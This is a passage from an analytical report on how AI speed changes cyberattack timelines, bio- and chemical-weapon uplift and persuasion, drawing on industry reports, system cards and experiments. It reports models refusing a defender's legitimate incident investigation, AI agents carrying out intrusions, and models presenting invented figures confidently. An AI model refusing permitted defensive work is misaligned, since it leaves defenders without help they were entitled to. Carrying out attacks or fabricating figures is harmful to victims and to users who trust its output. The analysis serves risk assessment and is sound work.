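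A 50% success rate may also be too low for the parts of an operation that allow only one try. In METR's tests, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, had a time horizon of about six and a half hours at 50% success and 55 minutes at 80%.

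## Attack times and defenders' response times

An attacker can gain a lot from speed without becoming more skilled, because an intrusion succeeds if it finishes before the defenders stop it. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that AI agents can help attackers by excelling at any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if they aren't better than people at the rest.

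### The defender's sequence

Defenders usually work through five stages: detecting the intruder, investigating what is going on, deciding what to do, containing the attack and repairing the weakness that let the intruder in. The first four determine whether the current attack succeeds, and the repair can stop the next attacker from getting in the same way.

SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, asks companies whether anyone would be paged within the hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. In a hypothetical case, an intruder uses a stolen password to log in to a ferry company's network at that hour, looking for customer records. A human intruder would need nine hours to find a way to the records and, because the connection is slow, one hour to copy them.

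| Stage | What happens | Time taken | Time since entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring software raises an alert | 20 min | 20 min |
| Investigate | An analyst wakes up, logs in and traces the intruder | 1 h 40 min | 2 h |
| Decide | A manager agrees to shut down online booking | 2 h | 4 h |
| Contain | The analyst disconnects the machines and cancels the password | 30 min | 4 h 30 min |
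| Repair | Staff replace the login system | 3 weeks | |

A human intruder is halfway to the records when the company contains the attack. An AI system with the same skills that thinks ten times faster reaches them after 54 minutes and finishes copying them after 1 hour 54 minutes, while the analyst is still investigating. A system that thinks 100 times faster finishes after 65 minutes, but the extra speed gives it no advantage against this company because the slower system also finishes before the attack is contained.

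If an attack needs H hours of thinking and L hours of waiting, and the defenders contain it after D hours, the attacker wins if

L + H/S < D

which means that S has to be greater than H/(D − L). For the ferry company this is 9/3.5, or about 2.6. If D is no longer than L, no speed-up is enough.

| Change to the defence | Contained after | Speed-up the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 h 30 min | 2.6 |
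| The alert comes after 1 minute instead of 20 | 4 h 11 min | 2.8 |
| The manager gives permission in advance | 2 h 30 min | 6 |
| Software disconnects the machine a minute after the alert | 21 min | none is enough |

Quicker detection hardly helps, because detection was already the shortest stage. A fast attacker exploits the delays in which the defence waits for a person. Automatic disconnection removes those delays, but even then an infinitely fast intruder would have copied about a third of the records in 21 minutes.

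Speed can also make up for inefficiency. An AI system that needs three times as many steps as the person but takes each one ten times faster finishes in 3 hours 42 minutes and still beats the original defence.

### Breakout times

The security company CrowdStrike introduced breakout time in 2018 as a measure of how long defenders have before an intruder spreads from the first machine to another. The average in the company's annual reports fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in 2018 to 48 minutes in 2025 and 29 minutes in 2026 (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*). CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and remediate within 60. A team that just met these targets would have finished before the average intruder spread in 2018, but too late by the averages in the 2025 and 2026 reports.

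The fourfold fall doesn't measure what AI agents have added, because the 29-minute average is for intrusions by criminals in 2025. The campaigns by AI agents that CrowdStrike described in October 2026 came later, between May and August of that year. The fastest breakout in the 2026 report took 27 seconds, and CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, later called it "human speed with better tools".

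A second security company found a similar trend. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, ReliaQuest found that the average time to spread fell 29% to 34 minutes in 2025. That implies about 48 minutes in 2024, close to CrowdStrike's figure.

Some of the largest falls come from a change in how criminals organise their work. Many intrusions involve an access broker, who breaks in and then hands the access to another group. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the median time for this handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a factor of more than 1,300. This did not require anyone to think faster. Mandiant attributes it partly to brokers now installing their partners' software before the handover.

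All three companies sell protection against these attacks, so they benefit from alarming figures, and they mostly see intrusions at their own customers. Public bodies with nothing to sell describe the same trend, though their statements don't confirm its size. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2026) says that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, mostly through familiar weaknesses.

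### Fifty times as many commands

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. If "dozens" means 30, the agents issue 50 times as many, but their attacks don't necessarily finish in a fiftieth of the time.

One reason is that many of the commands achieve nothing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they took more than 17,000 actions, most of which led nowhere, according to SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*. If an agent needs ten commands to get as far as a person gets with one, and it issues commands 50 times as fast, it progresses five times as fast.

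An hourly count of commands also doesn't distinguish a fast agent from several agents working at once. In a campaign against at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, one copy of Claude Code chose the tasks and another carried them out. When one organisation's defences blocked the first attempt, the agents switched to another method within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later they had five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. At 1,500 commands an hour, they would have issued about 425 commands in those 17 minutes. A person typing 30 an hour would need about 14 hours to issue as many, though a skilled person would probably need fewer commands.

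Waiting reduces the ratio further. In July, an AI agent took 12 minutes 42 seconds to complete an attack on a honeypot, a decoy computer that Amazon runs to attract attackers. Amazon logged 94 events, or about one every eight seconds. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said the agent could respond in under half a second. If all 94 responses were that fast, making them instant would have saved at most 47 seconds, or 6% of the attack. The rest of the time presumably went on waiting for programs to run, or on steps that needed more thought.

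CrowdStrike could watch the four groups of attackers because the groups had left their agents' files in publicly accessible folders. More careful attackers may work at a different pace.

Meyers said that the agents used known methods but worked faster and at greater volume. In its *Digital Defense Report 2026*, Microsoft similarly found that AI had cut the time attackers need to find passwords, spread through a network and steal data from days to minutes, but that none of the methods was new (reported in Coker, 2026). However, Eurasia Review describes a campaign against East Asian universities in which Amazon saw attackers find and exploit a previously unknown flaw. Some of the attackers' other long attempts failed.

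### Weaponising flaws and repairing them

Attackers and defenders also race over software flaws, on a timescale of days and weeks. Once people know of a flaw, attackers try to turn it into a working attack while defenders try to install a fix.

Microsoft puts the median time from discovery of a flaw in the wild to weaponisation at well below 24 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, found that organisations took a median of 43 days in 2026 to fully repair flaws attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to the Russian press report *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*.

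If the attack and repair times were counted from the same day, and attackers needed a day, an organisation with the median repair time would be exposed for about 42 days. Attackers who needed only an hour would lengthen this by just 2%. But an organisation that repaired the flaw in three days would be exposed for two days, and the same gain in attacker speed would lengthen its exposure by almost half. In June 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA set a three-day deadline for federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws, including some that attackers can exploit automatically.

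The Russian report also cites another study in which attackers were much slower. In 2025, an average of 44 days passed between the publication of a flaw and the first attempt to exploit it, down from 115 in 2024. This needn't contradict Microsoft's figure, because the two measures start from different events, and a few flaws that attackers exploit very late can raise an average without affecting a median.

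Attackers exploited less than 1% of software flaws in 2025, according to the security company VulnCheck. Microsoft expects a record 72,000 new entries in the public list of flaws in 2026, and at the 2025 rate attackers would use fewer than 720 of them. Defenders would gain more from knowing which ones than from repairing every flaw slightly faster. Microsoft nevertheless expects known but unrepaired flaws to pile up for several years, because people and AI systems are finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

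### An intrusion detected in 19 minutes

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a non-profit, staffed mainly by volunteers, that looks for software flaws and warns the people affected. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws in its helpdesk software to take full control of a server. DIVD said this took seconds because AI agents were involved.

Columbus reports response times published by DIVD, which detected the attack in 19 minutes. DIVD then took 19 hours to mount its first response, which included drawing up a plan, and another nine hours to contain the attack. Detection made up about 1% of the total, so instant detection would still have left the attackers with 28 hours. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with staff on duty at night should respond faster.

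The attackers were fast but not very good. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy" in statements quoted by Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). The agent still stole data, even though it spoiled its own attempt to intercept network traffic by guessing passwords at the same time. Its code comments also explained its actions in enough detail to make the investigation easier.

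DIVD says its staff's response and network segmentation both helped limit the damage. Segmentation puts barriers between sections of a network. These barriers work even before anyone notices an intruder, so they don't depend on how quickly defenders respond.

Working fast can also make an attacker easier to detect. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that agents can leave bursts of activity that reveal them. An agent that slows down to a few dozen commands an hour to avoid this loses much of its speed advantage.

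Defenders may lose because they notice an attack late rather than because it is fast. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described an attack on one of his customers in which agents got past two-factor authentication, stole data and encrypted the file system in 14 minutes. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* notes that nobody has independently verified his account. The customer noticed only after about four and a half hours, when the encrypted systems began to fail. If no alarm went off before that, a human attacker who took all night might have succeeded too.

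### Too many attacks at once

Response times also depend on how many attacks arrive. If a team can handle ten incidents a week and twelve arrive, its backlog grows by two a week. After ten weeks, a new victim waits two weeks before anyone starts work. Attackers can cause this delay with either many slow copies of an AI system or a few fast ones.

In late 2026, Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and incident-response firms. Most reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, and many put it between 30% and 100% (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, The Business Times). Sygnia, an Israeli firm, said it turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Whatever caused the rise, victims who can't find a response team wait longer for help. Many of the surveyed firms sell such help, and their counts don't show how many of the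 attacks involved AI.

### Who gains from speed

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI might change them. He concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer.

Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to attack and when. They also have less bureaucracy. Wilson, in *What happened in Black October?*, quotes a journalist saying that attackers don't face the regulations, audits and corporate approvals that slow defenders down. But defenders design and monitor their own networks, and an attacker has to get through every layer of protection.

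An attacker can need only one success to enter a network, but still have to get through every layer of defense inside it to reach the valuable data. If a network has 100 possible entry points and an attacker has an independent 2% chance at each, the chance of getting in is about 87%. If the attacker must then pass five barriers, each of which stops half of the intruders who reach it, the overall chance of reaching the data is under 3%.

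Lohn also lists the time an attack takes as an advantage for defenders. Higher serial speed directly reduces this advantage and makes the defenders' bureaucracy a greater handicap. Most of the other advantages on the list have little to do with how fast anyone thinks.

**Automating the response.** Defenders can also use AI for the slow stages. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells such services, recommends that organisations approve some actions in advance, such as isolating machines or withdrawing access, so that software can take them immediately. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* adds that managers should agree on which risks to accept.

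Those risks include false alarms. If the ferry company's software checks 500 harmless logins a day and wrongly blocks 1% of them, it locks out five people daily. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try a different target. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that unreliable AI therefore favours attackers, especially those who don't mind causing collateral damage.

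Investigation is safer to automate, because a wrong conclusion doesn't shut anything down by itself. Hugging Face first noticed the July intrusion through AI-assisted detection. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the 17,000 actions, which took hours and wouldn't have been practical by hand. The first models it tried refused to help, because their safety rules couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an open model on its own computers instead. A defender who discovers this problem during an attack loses time while the attacker continues.

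**Finding flaws before release.** A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it. In a contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, seven teams' AI systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing in August 2025. Schneier and his co-authors, who call the idea speculative, imagine companies making such searches a routine part of development and repairing the flaws automatically before release, so that attackers would have no time to exploit them. Software already in use would remain vulnerable until its owners installed the repairs. Attackers may therefore benefit first and defenders later, as Microsoft also expects.

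Older automated tools cost almost nothing to run, so a defender could use them everywhere. Withers points out that the most capable AI often does better the longer it runs, but the extra computing costs money. A defender has to pay to search everything, while an attacker can choose a small part.

If, hypothetically, a thorough search costs $500 per system, a company with 2,000 systems pays $1 million to search them all. An attacker who picks the 20 most promising ones pays $10,000. Faster hardware can widen the gap because speed costs extra, as with the premium services described earlier. The attacker can pay for it on 20 systems more easily than the defender can on 2,000.

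Defenders can share some of the cost. If 1,000 companies run the same program, its maker can search it for flaws once on behalf of them all. Each company still has to check its own passwords and settings, because these differ from place to place. Withers also notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. Last year's best search therefore becomes affordable for defenders, but attackers can buy this year's better one. His argument depends on whether better models keep finding flaws that cheaper ones miss. He expects them to, because complex software contains a practically inexhaustible number of flaws. When he wrote, he thought AI still helped defenders slightly more than attackers, but that the cost of computing was one thing that could change this.

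### Fast tactics and slow operations

Lohn also examined 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had collected. According to two of these propositions, tactics move at network speed, but operations and strategy move more slowly. Tactics are the individual moves inside a network, an operation is a whole campaign, and strategy concerns what the campaign is for.

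Breakout times and command rates measure how fast an attack is carried out. Withers explains that attacks already run at machine speed once they start, while reconnaissance, planning and tool-building can take months. If preparation takes six months and execution takes an hour, making execution ten times faster saves 54 minutes, while making preparation ten times faster saves more than five months.

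Faster preparation would matter most to states. An army that wants to disable a power grid on the day of an invasion has to break in long beforehand and keep its access, often without knowing which targets it will need. Much of that work ends up being useless. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If a state could prepare an attack in days, it could choose its targets after settling its war plan.

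Most attackers haven't reached that point. In most campaigns that Microsoft observed up to June 2026, people still chose the targets, made the operational decisions and carried out the most complex intrusions, though the company expects these limits to fade soon.

Strategic decisions would remain slower, because governments have to interpret an attack and agree on a response. Withers worries that two states with fully automated attacks could do each other serious damage before their diplomats had spoken. A state could reduce that risk by automating its defences, but automating its counterattacks as well would give its leaders even less time to stop the conflict from escalating.

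## Biological weapons, chemical weapons and persuasion

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes laboratory work as well as thinking, and persuading someone takes some of that person's time. How much fast thinking helps with a hazardous task therefore depends on whether thinking, physical processes or other people limit how quickly it can be done.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread dangerous technology, distinguishes weapons that are hard to make because of the expertise required from those that are hard to make because of the materials. Nuclear weapons need enriched material and large factories, so free expert advice would remove little of their cost. The essay argues that biological weapons depend far more on knowledge. Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had plenty of money but failed in its attempts to use biological weapons because its members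 didn't understand what they were growing.

That argument is more about the quality of thinking than its speed. Members who thought 100 times faster could have read far more in the same number of weeks, but they would still have had to recognise their mistakes, and their cultures would have grown no faster.

### A twelve-week laboratory project

Suppose a dairy wants a bacterial culture that gives its cheese more flavour. The project takes 12 weeks, or 60 working days, in three rounds. In each round, staff spend four days choosing cultures and analysing results, and 16 days growing bacteria, making small cheeses and testing them. Laboratory work takes up 80% of the time.

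An AI system that does the desk work 100 times faster needs about an hour for all three rounds, but the laboratory work still takes 48 days. The whole project therefore takes about 48 days instead of 60, which is about 1.25 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast desk work could not reduce the total below 48 days.

Work on biological or chemical weapons has the same two parts. Reading the literature, comparing options and planning experiments are mostly thinking. Growing organisms, carrying out reactions and testing the products take time that faster thinking doesn't shorten. The waits may be shorter in chemistry, where many reactions take hours rather than weeks. But governments control many of the materials, and a supplier who refuses an order can stop a project. *AI and Cheap Weapons* raises the concern that AI could help people get around such controls, which would again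 depend on knowledge rather than speed.

Hands-on skill affects how often an experiment has to be repeated. If careless handling ruined half of the dairy's rounds, the project would need six rounds on average instead of three. Even with the fast system doing all the desk work, the project would take about 96 days, far longer than the original staff needed.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried to complete five biology tasks without a teacher. The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading language models of the time, with some of the safety filters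 switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 did in the group with language models (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful.

The models helped more with parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference close to statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range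 from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants with language models first requested materials sooner than those without, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

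Faster models would have saved these participants little time. They sent an average of 23 prompts in each day's four-hour session, or about one every ten minutes. If each answer took 20 seconds, a tenfold speed-up would have saved each person about seven minutes a day.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the lower rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the results don't show whether a novice could complete a whole project alone.

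The trial also doesn't measure what newer models can do. Since mid-2025, models have improved, people have become more used to working with them, and some newer systems include specialised biology tools. But models already did very well on written biology tests in 2025, and that didn't lead to success in the laboratory. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, while experts averaged 0.22. The test didn't measure how many novices would finish the core tasks with that model's help.

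### What the 2026 system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, reports on the testing of new models. Many of the biology tests in them involve planning, the part of the work that speed shortens. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early example, in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Of the seven companies the institute examined, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

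In June 2026, Anthropic published the results of a harmless planning exercise with Claude Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Expert graders estimated that without AI the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days, with an average of 72.5.

Sixteen hours is two working days, so the average implies a task speed-up of about 36. This figure is rough because nobody timed a team without AI. If the graders were thinking of one person's working days, the saving in labour is half as large, since each team had two people. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

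Three of the teams in the exercise included specialists in plant disease and three had only general biologists, yet two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model, so for them it did more than save time.

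Anthropic also asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios with the models and rate the help they received from 0 to 4. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated a Claude model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

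In the June tests, five three-person teams without the relevant expertise reported that the model gave them moderate to high help with most parts of a biological scenario. The help was weakest for acquiring and producing the agent, where physical work matters most, and every plan had critical gaps. In chemistry, plans that looked plausible on paper faced physical and manufacturing problems that the model couldn't solve.

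The models also made mistakes that could waste weeks of laboratory time, including quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Mythos 5 presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, and testers could detect the invented ones only by recalculating them. Users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors than users who didn't. A novice therefore gets the plan as quickly as an expert but is more likely to start a slow experiment that can't work.

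Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern ability rather than speed. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic treats both models as if they had passed it. A model passes the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that neither model had reached it, but said the decision was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and increase their chance of success.

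Outside testers work under similar limits. The knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compare the model's answers to difficult questions about laboratory work with those of experts with doctorates, but they don't involve completing an experiment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the newest automated test for Anthropic's higher threshold dates from May 2026, about three months before the model came out.

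### Fewer slow experiments

The dairy's 1.25-fold limit assumes that the fast system runs the same experiments as the staff. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, as *AI 2027* argues about AI research, and an automated laboratory might run more of them at once.

Suppose one candidate culture in 25 works and a dairy's laboratory can test ten per round. Each round then has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.96^10) of finding a good one, so the dairy needs three rounds on average. If a system could predict results well enough that one in five of the candidates tested worked, the chance would rise to about 89%. Robots that tested 50 ordinary candidates per round would raise it nearly as much.

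| Method | Average number of rounds | Average time | Progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3 | 60 days | 1 |
| Fast system, same experiments | 3 | 48 days | 1.25 |
| Fast system, better candidates | 1.1 | 18 days | 3.3 |
| Fast system, 50 candidates per round | 1.1 | 18 days | 3.2 |
| Fast system, both improvements | 1 | 16 days | 3.7 |

Either improvement helps far more than faster thinking alone. Combining them adds little, because the dairy needs at least one round and the bacteria still take 16 days to grow. Robots could shorten the handling within a round, but not the growth.

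There is some evidence that models can make better predictions. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how well unfamiliar genetic sequences would work. Its average score was above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people, who had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours for running its tools. In another test, it predicted which altered protein shells, of a type used in gene therapy, would assemble properly. Anthropic says such predictions can be used to filter experiments, which raises the share that succeed.

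Models have also improved real laboratory work. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* reports that OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Red Queen Bio tested GPT-5 over several rounds of experiments, and that lab tests confirmed new mechanisms it had proposed. The system was tightly controlled, and the model still needed results from each round before it could improve on them.

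The counter-argument is strongest where good data already exist and researchers can test many candidates side by side, and weaker where each test is slow and has no substitute. A drug company, for example, can filter candidates by computer but eventually has to test them in people. Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and underestimated how problems add up over a long series of laboratory steps, so it might not yet save as many experiments as its prediction scores suggest.

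### Conversations at the listener's pace

In persuasion, the other person's reading and replying take up most of the time. Someone who needs two minutes to read a message and type an answer will still need two minutes, however quickly the AI writes its own messages.

A model writes a 300-word message, or about 400 tokens, in five seconds at 80 tokens a second and in about half a second at 750. If the listener takes two minutes to respond, the higher speed shortens each exchange by only about 4%, but it lets the model hold more conversations at once. During those two minutes, the slower model could write to about 24 other people and the faster one to over 200.

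AI systems can also prepare faster than people. A person reading steadily for eight hours covers about 144,000 words. By the estimate given earlier, a model the size of Llama 3 70B could read the same amount in about 14 seconds. A system can therefore learn a great deal about a subject, or about a particular listener, before it sends its first message.

Fraud follows the same pattern. Suppose a swindler gains each victim's trust by writing to them for ten minutes a day over six weeks. In an eight-hour day, the swindler can write to 48 victims. A system that writes 60 times faster could handle nearly 3,000, but each victim would still take six weeks to trust it. Banks and relatives would have just as long to notice each fraud, though there would be many more frauds.

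### AI against expert persuaders

The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a randomly assigned human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

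The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who canvass the public, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
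| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human message length and delay | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

No individual human estimate in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their small gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

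The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and delay. With these limits, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues changed message length and delay together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. They think the number of factual claims matters most. The limits reduced the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. The limited AI had almost as many exchanges per conversation as the unlimited one, so the drop in claims must have come mainly from shorter messages, not from the delay.

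The number of claims doesn't explain everything, though. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the limited AI, which made 12. Delay might also have an effect, because long messages that arrive quickly may leave a listener less time to think of objections. Separating the two explanations would require testing long messages with a delay and short messages without one.

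Speed matters even if length is the real cause, because a fast writer can fit more into each message before the listener gives up. At the debaters' writing rate, a 294-word message would take almost nine minutes, and the study's software ended any conversation after four minutes of inactivity. The study probably exaggerates the advantage of speed, because persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

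Making more claims did not necessarily make a model more accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners mostly could not tell them apart. A model takes no longer to write a false claim than a true one, but a listener needs time to check either.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

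Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign that wanted lasting results might have to keep talking to the same people, which would be easier for a system that can hold many conversations at once.

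The listeners were paid volunteers, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would ignore the first message. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader's reach may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. Online platforms can restrict access to their users. People may also trust friends and doctors more than a stranger who writes quickly.

### Hazardous tasks by limiting factor

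The table is a rough classification of common tasks, on the assumption that the system is good enough to do the thinking.

| Area | Task | Main limit | Effect of faster thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Studying the target and preparing tools | Thinking | Large |
| Cyberattack | Moving through a network | Thinking, then the response time of programs | Large at first, then smaller |
| Cyberattack | Waiting for someone to open a message or install an update | Other people's time | Almost none |
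| Biological | Reading, planning and analysing results | Thinking | Large |
| Biological | Growing and testing organisms | Physical processes | Small, unless better planning avoids experiments |
| Biological | Handling samples | Physical work and practice | Small |
| Chemical | Planning and comparing options | Thinking | Large |
| Chemical | Making and testing substances | Physical processes | Small, unless better planning avoids experiments |
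| Chemical | Obtaining controlled materials | Other people's decisions | Almost none |
| Persuasion and fraud | Researching the subject and the listener | Thinking | Large |
| Persuasion and fraud | Holding one conversation | The listener's time | Little time saved, but longer messages |
| Persuasion and fraud | Reaching many people | Access and attention | More conversations at once |
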